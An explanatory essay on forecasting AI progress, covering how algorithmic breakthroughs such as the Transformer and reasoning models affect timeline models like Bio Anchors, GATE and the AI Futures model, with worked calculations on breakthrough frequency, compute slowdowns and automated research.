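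The record at the time of the contest was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected it to rise by 0.67 in log-odds, which correct for the S-shape of benchmark scores, but it rose by 2.61, almost four times as much. Google's Minerva, which reasoned step by step before answering, achieved this result. The paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting appeared about halfway between the forecast and the deadline, so the forecasters could not have read it, but they also underestimated the chance that something like it would appear.

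Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's next contest, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that experts did worse than the forecasters. It also describes how scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, rose only from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024, which led many people to expect that meaningful progress would take years. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored about 76 percent in December 2024.

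Over longer periods, some people have expected far too much progress. As a young man, Yudkowsky spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) records that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in a 1988 book that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, however, reads Moravec as expecting AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Moravec's forecast of computing power was nearly exact, since supercomputers reached his figure in 2008.

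AI systems now make forecasts of this kind themselves. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes one test of DeepSeek-R1, whose training data ended in July 2024. The question was whether a model with fewer than 355 billion parameters would pass three demanding benchmark thresholds by August 2025, as GLM-4.5 did. R1 answered yes with 70 percent confidence and chose the right mechanism, a mixture-of-experts design, from a list of options. When asked for a date, it gave July 2026, which was eleven months too late and contradicted its first answer. This is a clear example of a forecast that gets the idea right and the date wrong, but it is a single illustrative case, and choosing an already published design from a list is much easier than thinking of a new one.

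### Why a large gain can look small

The size of an innovation's gain may be harder to foresee than the idea itself. If the gain grows with compute, as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM appears to, a small-scale experiment will understate it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists this implication under "Difficulty of Early Identification".

A worked case shows how misleading a small test can be. Suppose a laboratory tries out ideas with a thousandth of the compute it will use in its final training run. If an idea's gain is proportional to compute to the power of 0.35, the gain at full scale is 1000^0.35, or about 11, times the gain in the test:

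| Idea | Gain in the small test | Gain at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| A refinement that helps equally at any scale | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| An idea whose gain grows with compute | 1.2 | 13 |
| Another such idea, harmful at small scale | 0.5 | 5.6 |

A laboratory that kept only the best result from its small tests would choose the refinement and discard the other two. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of the third kind, an algorithm that would lower performance in small models but raise it in large ones. They argue that a limit on compute would hinder the discovery of such methods as well as their use.

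Chinchilla scaling is a past example of an improvement that was hard to see at small scale. Following the older advice from Kaplan and colleagues wastes a great deal of compute at 10^24 FLOP, but so little at 10^20 that the waste is easy to miss. The correction came two years after the advice, when OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 with more than 10^23 FLOP. Later work cited by Gundlach and colleagues traces the mistake to experiments that used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and started every training run with a warm-up period of fixed length.

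The Transformer fits the argument less well. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, reported better translations for less training compute, and other researchers adopted it within about a year. People quickly recognised that it was better, but they could not tell from a small comparison that its lead would keep growing.

Testing at several scales would help. In the example above, an idea worth 1.2 at a thousandth of full compute would be worth 2.7 at a hundredth, and that rise would be a sign of something unusual. But only a few companies can afford a run at a hundredth of frontier scale. Josephson reports that, historically, the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A forecaster outside those companies usually sees only the published small-scale number, if there is one.

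### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought some of this ignorance was logically unavoidable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the course of history depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods what people will only know later. So nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that new knowledge shapes it. The intuition behind the second premise is that anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it.

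In AI, the argument is strongest for ideas that nobody has had yet. Anyone who could have described attention in 2010 in enough detail for an engineer to build it would have invented it then. The argument is weaker once an idea has been published, because forecasters then only have to predict what the idea will do. This still partly requires predicting future knowledge, since it depends on experiments nobody has run, but people can give sensible odds on an experiment's result in advance.

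Forecasting the yearly rate of progress is not self-contradictory, because predicting how much people will learn does not require predicting what they will learn. An insurer can similarly estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which. Popper himself said that his argument leaves room for some social predictions, such as economic predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. But the insurer has records of thousands of fires under fairly stable conditions, while AI forecasters have a few large innovations and no agreed way to measure them.

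### Cotra's forecast and Yudkowsky's objection

The best-known attempt to forecast the total is Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten (2022), Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, using 2020 methods. She then reduced this requirement each year to account for better algorithms, and asked when someone would be able and willing to pay for the remaining compute.

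Her estimates of the requirement drew on analogies with biology. They ranged from 10^24 FLOP, for the computation a brain performs during childhood, to 10^41, for the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said the full distribution spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The report estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

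Cotra considered two kinds of algorithmic progress: steady improvement, and the chance of a breakthrough that would take training a transformative model from impossible to "broadly feasible". For steady improvement, she started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had found for image classifiers and lengthened it to two to three years, which is an efficiency gain of 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year. She lengthened it because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress on a transformative model, which may also require solving several separate problems. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this part of her model.

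Cotra's estimates left out some possible breakthroughs. Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that a new kind of algorithm, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, might do nearly everything a brain can without the enormous amount of trial and error that the estimates assume. He said that such possibilities were "essentially not modeled in Bio Anchors at all".

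Yudkowsky thought this gap made the whole calculation worthless for predicting when AI would arrive. He said the date depends on the compute available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute is needed at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a usable graph. He thought it predictable that a better method would replace the current one within thirty years and reduce the compute needed. But only the few researchers already working on that method could say what it would be, and its date was even harder to predict. He noted that people had predicted heavier-than-air flight and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. He selected these two examples, so they don't show how such predictions usually turn out.

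He also applied Cotra's rate to the past. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute and without the Transformer or anything else invented after 2017. They should also have been able to reach professional-level Go with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He clearly thought both claims were absurd.

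Later evidence supports him on GPT-2. The LSTM experiments imply a gap of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and GPT-2 used more compute than that. The figure is an extrapolation, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly 40 for the factor of two to hold. The same evidence counts against his larger conclusion. A 77-fold gap is still a finite amount of compute, so the idea of effective compute still holds. The errors were in the size of the assumed rate and in treating it as the same at every scale.

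The evidence from chess is mixed, as it is for Go. Christiano compared the program that won the world computer championship in 1995 with a modern one. About twenty years of better algorithms would have let a team win in 1995 with roughly 50 times less compute. That is an improvement of 1.2-fold a year, even slower than Cotra's rate. But when he asked how much compute the old program would need to play at the level of 2015, the answer was that it "basically just can't" be scaled up that far. The second comparison is the relevant one for a forecaster, who has to predict new abilities from old methods.

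Another commenter, Mark Xu, proposed a way to reconcile the two results. Each algorithm has a range of compute over which more compute helps, beyond which returns decline. Old and new methods perform about equally well within the old method's range, and a new method mainly extends that range. Capability could then follow compute fairly smoothly as long as researchers kept finding new methods in time. Vanessa Kosoy replied that it would be suspicious if a single smooth curve held across very different algorithms. Xu's proposal explains why breakthroughs might barely affect a trend, but it assumes that researchers always find the next method soon after the old one stops benefiting much from more compute, which the critic doubts.

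If nobody knows how much compute the eventual method will need, as Yudkowsky argued, it could need more than Cotra estimated as well as less, so AI could also take longer. Astral Codex Ten points out that Moravec's forecast, Yudkowsky's main example of the same mistake, was too early. Yudkowsky partly conceded this weakness in his argument, replying that he thought Bio Anchors was uninformative on its own terms and that he had separate reasons for believing AI would come sooner.

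### Alexander's review

Alexander returned to the dispute in 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in Astral Codex Ten. By then a median forecast in the 2050s looked far too late to most people in the field. Using a 2025 report card by John Crox and data from Epoch AI, Alexander concluded that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and a successor model by Tom Davidson had implied 3.6-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which was 3.0-fold a year rather than the implied 1.3-fold.

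Compounding makes this error enormous. Over five years the forecast falls short by (10.7 / 3.6)^5, or about 230 times, which is about 2.3 years of growth at the faster rate. Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed to cover it, if each rate stayed constant, would be:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
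|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress removes more than eight of the ten years. The 2024 acceleration, measured as a jump in the Capabilities Index, was worth less than half a year. A modest error in the rate can throw off a long forecast more than missing any one breakthrough.

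Alexander concludes that Cotra was mostly right to bet on smooth, measurable progress, and that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has occurred. He treats the arrival of reasoning models as an interesting kink in the trend, probably too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, by contrast, even a relatively small shift within deep learning would upset the calculation if it made compute requirements halve faster than every two years. Reasoning training was worth about a factor of 10 on the benchmarks where it helped. That equals seven to ten years of progress at Cotra's rate, but only about two if efficiency triples every year, so whether it counts as a breakthrough depends on the rate the forecaster assumed beforehand.

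An older breakthrough may also account for part of the missing factor. Cotra took her rate from image classifiers, none of which was a Transformer. The threefold rate comes from language models, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a large part of it is the Transformer's growing advantage over older networks. In that case the forecast did miss a breakthrough. The Transformer had been published three years earlier, but the size of its advantage was not yet public knowledge. Alexander instead suggests that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which most of the possible savings had already been found, and that progress is faster on hard tasks.

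The corrected numbers call for some caution. Alexander gives 3.6 as both the total growth that the forecasters assumed and the actual growth of compute alone. Crox's report card, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, puts the original assumption at about 2.5-fold and the actual figure at about 12-fold, a larger error than Alexander reports. The threefold algorithmic rate matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but their data end in 2023, so the match is weak evidence of how steady progress was after that. If MIRI's much higher estimate for 2023 to 2025 also held at the frontier, even the corrected forecast would be much too slow.

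The rate also does not explain everything. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and suggests that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. In Crox's account, though, the new growth rates move the date of full economic automation only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from the assumption that 2024 AI systems could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which lowers the compute required for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. That assumption is hard to check. Full automation had also not happened when Alexander wrote, so the 2030 date counts as a success only because it agrees with what many people now believe.

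Cotra's wrong rate was also a failure of her method, which required a long-run rate and relied mainly on evidence from six image classifiers to estimate it. Her sensitivity analysis gave less than a 10 percent chance to timelines as short as the current median. But the mistake was foreseeable. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that progress would be faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it gave quantities such as algorithmic efficiency a single fixed value instead of a range that changes over time.

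## How can a forecast allow for breakthroughs that have not happened yet?

Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had used single values where she needed ranges. Forecasters can also allow for breakthroughs in other ways, each based on a different assumption. In the table, "paradigm" means a basic approach to building AI, such as training large language models.

| Treatment | Assumption |
|---|---|
| One fixed rate | Breakthroughs will be about as frequent and as large as in the past, and will average out |
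| A probability distribution over the rate | Progress is steady, but nobody knows its exact pace |
| A steady rate plus random breakthroughs | Small gains are regular, while large ones arrive at unpredictable times with a known average frequency and size |
| Separate scenarios | A new paradigm could make the old trend irrelevant, so it needs its own forecast |

A fixed rate gives the same five-year forecast for the small-step and large-step fields, but the forecast is far less reliable for the large-step field.

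A forecast can at least show some of the uncertainty by giving a distribution over the rate of progress. For example, Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. If the true rate is constant but unknown, the interval after five years runs from 32-fold (2^5) to about 310 million-fold (50^5). If the interval instead describes how much progress varies from year to year, and each year is independent of the others, good and bad years partly cancel. The five-year interval then shrinks to between about 2,700-fold and 3.7 million-fold, assuming the logarithms of the yearly gains follow a bell curve. A few years of good measurements would narrow the range a lot if the rate is constant, but if progress varies randomly, one fast year does little to predict the next.

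A forecaster who adds random breakthroughs to a steady rate first has to remove past breakthroughs from that rate. If efficiency has tripled each year on average, and tenfold breakthroughs supplied half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, then ordinary gains come to √3, or about 1.7-fold a year. A forecaster who keeps the threefold rate and adds new breakthroughs at the same pace as the old ones will expect 3 × √3, or about 5.2-fold a year, and after ten years the forecast will be 243 times too high.

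A forecast can use a separate scenario for a breakthrough that the old trend cannot measure. Cotra allowed for such a breakthrough, one that would make training "broadly feasible". Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, similarly think that thirty years of progress in one year is more likely to come from a paradigm shift than from the 30 orders of magnitude of extra efficiency that would otherwise be needed. Combining the scenarios is difficult. If one centres on 2030 and the other on 2050, their average is 2040, which is not the most likely year in either.

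### What current models do

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, has an equation for algorithmic progress:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

S is software efficiency, R is spending on software research, and θ sets how productive the research is. If φ is positive, ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps. The last term slows progress as efficiency approaches a ceiling, S_max. For example, if the ceiling is a million times the starting efficiency S₀, then once efficiency has risen a thousandfold, progress is half as fast as it would be without the ceiling.

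The rate in *GATE* therefore responds to spending, but for any given path of spending the equation produces a smooth curve, with no term for an invention that arrives by chance. *GATE* acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute combines two kinds of progress. A new architecture might handle tasks previously out of reach while barely reducing the compute needed for tasks AI could already do. The paper says researchers understand the relationship between the two too poorly to model them separately. In an optional extension, investors are unsure how much effective compute automation requires and learn from what happens. This allows for a requirement that turns out to be lower than expected, but not for a new kind of algorithm that lowers the requirement partway through the forecast period.

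*GATE* resembles an earlier model by Tom Davidson. According to AI Futures Project, both divide AI research into many tasks, automate more of them as effective compute grows, and use the extra research to improve software efficiency. Davidson's model also has other feedback loops. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, better AI attracts more investment and speeds up hardware progress. Such loops can make a smooth model produce very fast change. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the model has AI going from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. An abrupt change in the economy would therefore not be evidence of a conceptual breakthrough.

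The AI Futures Project model extrapolates METR's time horizons instead of estimating a compute requirement from the brain. It adjusts the trend for changes in computing power, human labour and the automation of research, then runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities (Monte Carlo simulation). This gives a more elaborate distribution over rates than Ho's, but the model still has no separate term for a new paradigm. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, asks whether it should include one, as a yearly chance that the trend's slope changes.

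Such a term would make long forecasts much more uncertain, because a change in slope has a larger effect the earlier it happens. Suppose a score rises by 15 points a year and the slope then doubles. By the end of the fifth year, the doubling adds 60 points if it happens after one year, but only 15 if it happens after four.

The modellers adjust the model's results to allow for what it leaves out. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages, and moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range on both sides. He gave a 6 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can, would still not exist in 2050. These adjustments are judgements, and nobody can check whether they are the right size to allow for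 breakthroughs.

### How long until the next breakthrough?

To include an explicit term for breakthroughs, a forecaster needs to know how often they arrive. AI Futures Project mentions a rule of thumb based on Lindy's law, that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. In May 2026 Scott Alexander applied the law to paradigms in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was answering people who say that AGI must be far away because language models can never become AGI. He argues that even if they are right about language models, the next paradigm could come soon.

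The law follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the arrival of one paradigm and the arrival of its successor. For something a years old, the chance of a successor within t years is then:

t / (t + a)

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important successor is 3/(9 + 3), or 25 percent, within three years and 9/(9 + 9), or 50 percent, within nine. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after a little over five years and 50 percent after sixteen.

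His list of landmarks can also be used to estimate the chance of another one. After neural networks in the 1950s, it includes the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The last four are an average of 4.7 years apart. If landmarks arrive at random but at a constant average rate, the chance of another within t years is 1 − e^(−t/4.7). The chance reaches 25 percent after about 1.3 years and 50 percent after about 3.2 years.

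| Comparable breakthroughs | Method | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning | Lindy's law | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| The Transformer | Lindy's law | 3 years | 9 years |
| Reasoning models | Lindy's law | 8 months | 2 years |
| All landmarks from 1967 to 2024 | constant rate | 4.1 years | 9.9 years |
| Landmarks from 2010 to 2024 | constant rate | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |

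The median wait ranges from two to sixteen years, mostly because the definition of a breakthrough differs between rows. Someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning cannot estimate the wait for it from the average gap in a list that also includes chatbots.

The choice of method matters most for long waits. Lindy's law gives a 10 percent chance that the Transformer will have no successor for 81 years, while the constant rate of the last four landmarks gives a 10 percent chance of a wait longer than about 11 years. Under Lindy's law, the yearly chance of a successor also falls as the wait lengthens, because a paradigm that has survived for twenty years is likely to survive for many more, whereas a constant rate keeps that chance fixed.

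The constant-rate figures look more precise than they are because they rest on only three gaps. They also ignore the two years without a new landmark since 2024. A forecaster who starts with almost no idea of the rate and counts three arrivals in the 16 years after 2010 would put the chance of no arrival in the next *t* years at (16 / (16 + t))^3. The median wait is then 4.2 years instead of 3.2. With one arrival in *a* years, the same method gives Lindy's law exactly, so the law amounts to a constant-rate forecast based on a single event.

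The list itself may also be unreliable. The gaps between its breakthroughs since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, which could mean that breakthroughs are speeding up, or only that recent ones seem more important. In 1970, Lindy's law would have given even odds of a successor to the multi-layer perceptron by 1973, but the next breakthrough on the list came in 2010.

Alexander considers whether the easiest discoveries have already been made. He argues that fields usually gain researchers as ideas get harder to find, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers unusually fast. He therefore treats the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait for a breakthrough. The long gap on his list makes that bound doubtful, though the field was far smaller during that gap.

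He also considers the delay between an invention and its full effect. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to the time needed to build up computing power, which companies now have. Part of the delay was also the wait for RLHF, a second innovation that ChatGPT relied on.

As that second innovation shows, the whole argument assumes that AGI is only one breakthrough away. If AGI needs two, and they arrive at the rate of the last four landmarks, there is a 25 percent chance of having both within 4.5 years and a 50 percent chance within 7.8 years. This is still much sooner than "some vague indefinite future", Alexander's phrase for the view he opposes.

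### Would a new paradigm continue the old trend?

Alexander goes further and argues that a new paradigm might hardly affect the forecast. He writes that past paradigms let scaling continue when extra compute no longer improved results under the old one. Companies have little reason to risk a new approach while language models keep improving. If the models stop improving, he expects companies to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from the same point and at the same rate. The current trend would therefore be the best forecast even for someone who thinks language models will fail.

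This makes three separate predictions: a short wait, no jump, and no change of slope.

The short wait depends on a supply of good ideas that companies have not yet tried at scale. If companies had to wait for a new discovery, and discoveries came at the rate of the last four landmarks, the chance of getting one within six months would be only about 10 percent. There is some evidence for such a supply, since attention, RLHF and step-by-step reasoning were all published well before they had a wide effect. But an idea whose gain grows with compute may look poor in a small test, and identifying it could then take much longer than a few months.

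The evidence on jumps and slopes gives less support to extending the old trend. In the LSTM experiments, the Transformer improved faster with scale than the architecture it replaced. Scores on the Capabilities Index jumped and began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. Ordinary models were still improving when o1 appeared, so companies did not wait for the old approach to fail. In both cases, extending the old trend would have given a forecast that was too low, though better than assuming that progress would stop.

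Byrnes expects a much larger departure. He thinks a paradigm other than language models will eventually lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that the transition will be sudden. He gives two reasons. The new paradigm would not get its abilities from training data, so people would not have to spend time collecting and improving that data. It would also need very little compute to go from an untrained state to AGI, so researchers could test and improve it much faster than they can language models.

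Byrnes distinguishes two views of machine learning. The first is that researchers quickly get close to the best possible efficiency for what they are trying to do, given their data and hardware. The second is that thousands of person-years of small improvements remain, worth orders of magnitude in total. If the second view is right, a new paradigm would start out inefficient and improve over years, giving people time to notice. Byrnes holds the first view, which is consistent with his estimate that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since the Transformer.

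He does not consider the history of language models strong evidence either way, and calls his account of it "a big if". His more important claim, about compute, has not been demonstrated by any existing system. If he is right, though, a forecast based on effective compute would fail completely, because the new method would not start from the level language models had reached. Of the four treatments, only the separate scenario can represent this.

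Other researchers expect that more scaling will not be enough, but they do not predict a sudden takeoff. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected another age of research to follow. He said a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

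His main reason is that models generalise poorly. They do well on benchmarks but fail in practical use, and he suspects that reinforcement learning or badly chosen data may be the cause. He also thinks reinforcement learning teaches a model relatively little for the compute it uses. He said his company was working on what is missing, but would not give details.

Sutskever expects scaling to keep helping, but he thinks something important is missing and is optimistic that researchers will find it fairly soon. The continued rise of the Capabilities Index in 2026 is weak evidence against this view, since he expects further gains and also argues that benchmark scores overstate practical ability. Models' performance on kinds of work they weren't trained for would be better evidence.

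Yann LeCun is more pessimistic about language models, which he calls "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that predicting text does not give a system the model of the physical world it needs for planning. Alexander notes that LeCun still thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, while another critic, Gary Marcus, expects it to combine deep learning with something else. If LeCun is right, the date of AGI depends on when researchers find an alternative to language models, and faster progress in language models brings AGI closer only if the models help researchers find it.

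### If compute growth slows

Like a new idea, slower growth in compute could break the trend. Most of the record comes from years when compute grew very quickly, and measured algorithmic progress may depend on that growth.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out one version of this dependence. They assume that time horizon depends only on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, grows through experiments, which need compute E of their own:

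growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

A grows at a steady rate only if the right-hand side stays constant. The fall in A^(−β) must exactly offset the rise in E^λ, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If experimental compute grows half as fast, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too. If training compute keeps its share of the total, its growth also slows, so the time horizon grows at half its former rate.

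A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and compute growth then falls to twofold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Time to grow 250,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth does not slow | 12-fold a year | 5 years |
| Compute slows, algorithmic progress does not | 6-fold a year | 6.9 years |
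| Both slow together | 3.5-fold a year | 10 years |

Treating the two trends as independent would hide more than half of the delay.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI reaches a 50 percent success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for an 80 percent success rate is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

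As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where each family's models were trained with the same methods. The logarithm of time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope for both families explained about 91 percent of the variation within them. This supports the link between compute and time horizon, but it does not test the link between compute and algorithmic progress, which they assumed. The fact that two trends both rose steadily from 2019 to 2025 does not show that one drove the other. In METR's later figures, the time horizon has doubled faster since 2024, which weakens the assumption that it grew at a constant rate.

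The result also depends on leaving human researchers out of the calculation. If their number kept growing as fast as before while compute growth slowed, algorithmic progress would slow by less. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that hiring and compute growth would slow together.

Scale-dependent innovations also link algorithmic progress to compute, but to the compute used in the final training run rather than in experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, though that figure is a guess. Given these links, a forecast that assumes slower compute growth should also assume slower algorithmic progress, with a wider range because nobody has measured how strongly it depends on compute.

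This may become relevant fairly soon for reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in early 2025 that they could not keep increasing compute for reinforcement learning at the same rate for more than one or two years.

### If AI does the research

Automated research could instead make breakthroughs arrive faster. According to AI Futures Project, people at Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI labour is starting to speed up their work. The project's modellers think there is probably some effect already, but they say its size is unclear.

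Speeding up research may not speed up discoveries by the same factor. If AI made landmarks arrive at twice the rate of the last four, the median wait for the next one would fall from 3.2 years to 1.6. But doubling research labour would probably not double that rate, because experiments also need compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models this with a standard economic formula in which labour can only partly replace compute. In its example, unlimited labour with fixed compute makes software progress at most about 32 times faster. With equal weight on the two inputs, the same formula gives a speedup of 2.8 times for ten times the labour and 6 times for a hundred times the labour.

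Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on the returns to software research, usually written r. If doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, r is 1. If r is above 1, AI that takes over research could improve itself faster and faster without extra compute, but if r is below 1, the acceleration fades. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and that many of them rely on the threefold yearly rate, so a faster rate would raise them. But they also include gains that may have come from larger training runs rather than research. If half of past progress depended on growing training compute, as Forethought suggests it might, the correct value would be half as large, so an estimate of 1.5 would become 0.75, below the threshold.

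AI systems that do research may have particular difficulty using new paradigms well. Today's models learned about the Transformer from a vast number of explanations and programs written by humans, but no such material exists for a technique that an AI has just invented. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". It expects the tax to slow progress but not stop it, because AI can generate its own examples, although doing so takes resources.

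Kokotajlo expects the automation of AI research to come before the next paradigm. Current AI needs far more data than people do and does not keep learning on the job, and he considers both plausible obstacles. But he thinks scaled-up versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research even if neither problem is solved, and that paradigm shifts would follow soon afterwards. A forecaster who agrees should raise the yearly chance of a new paradigm as language models improve.
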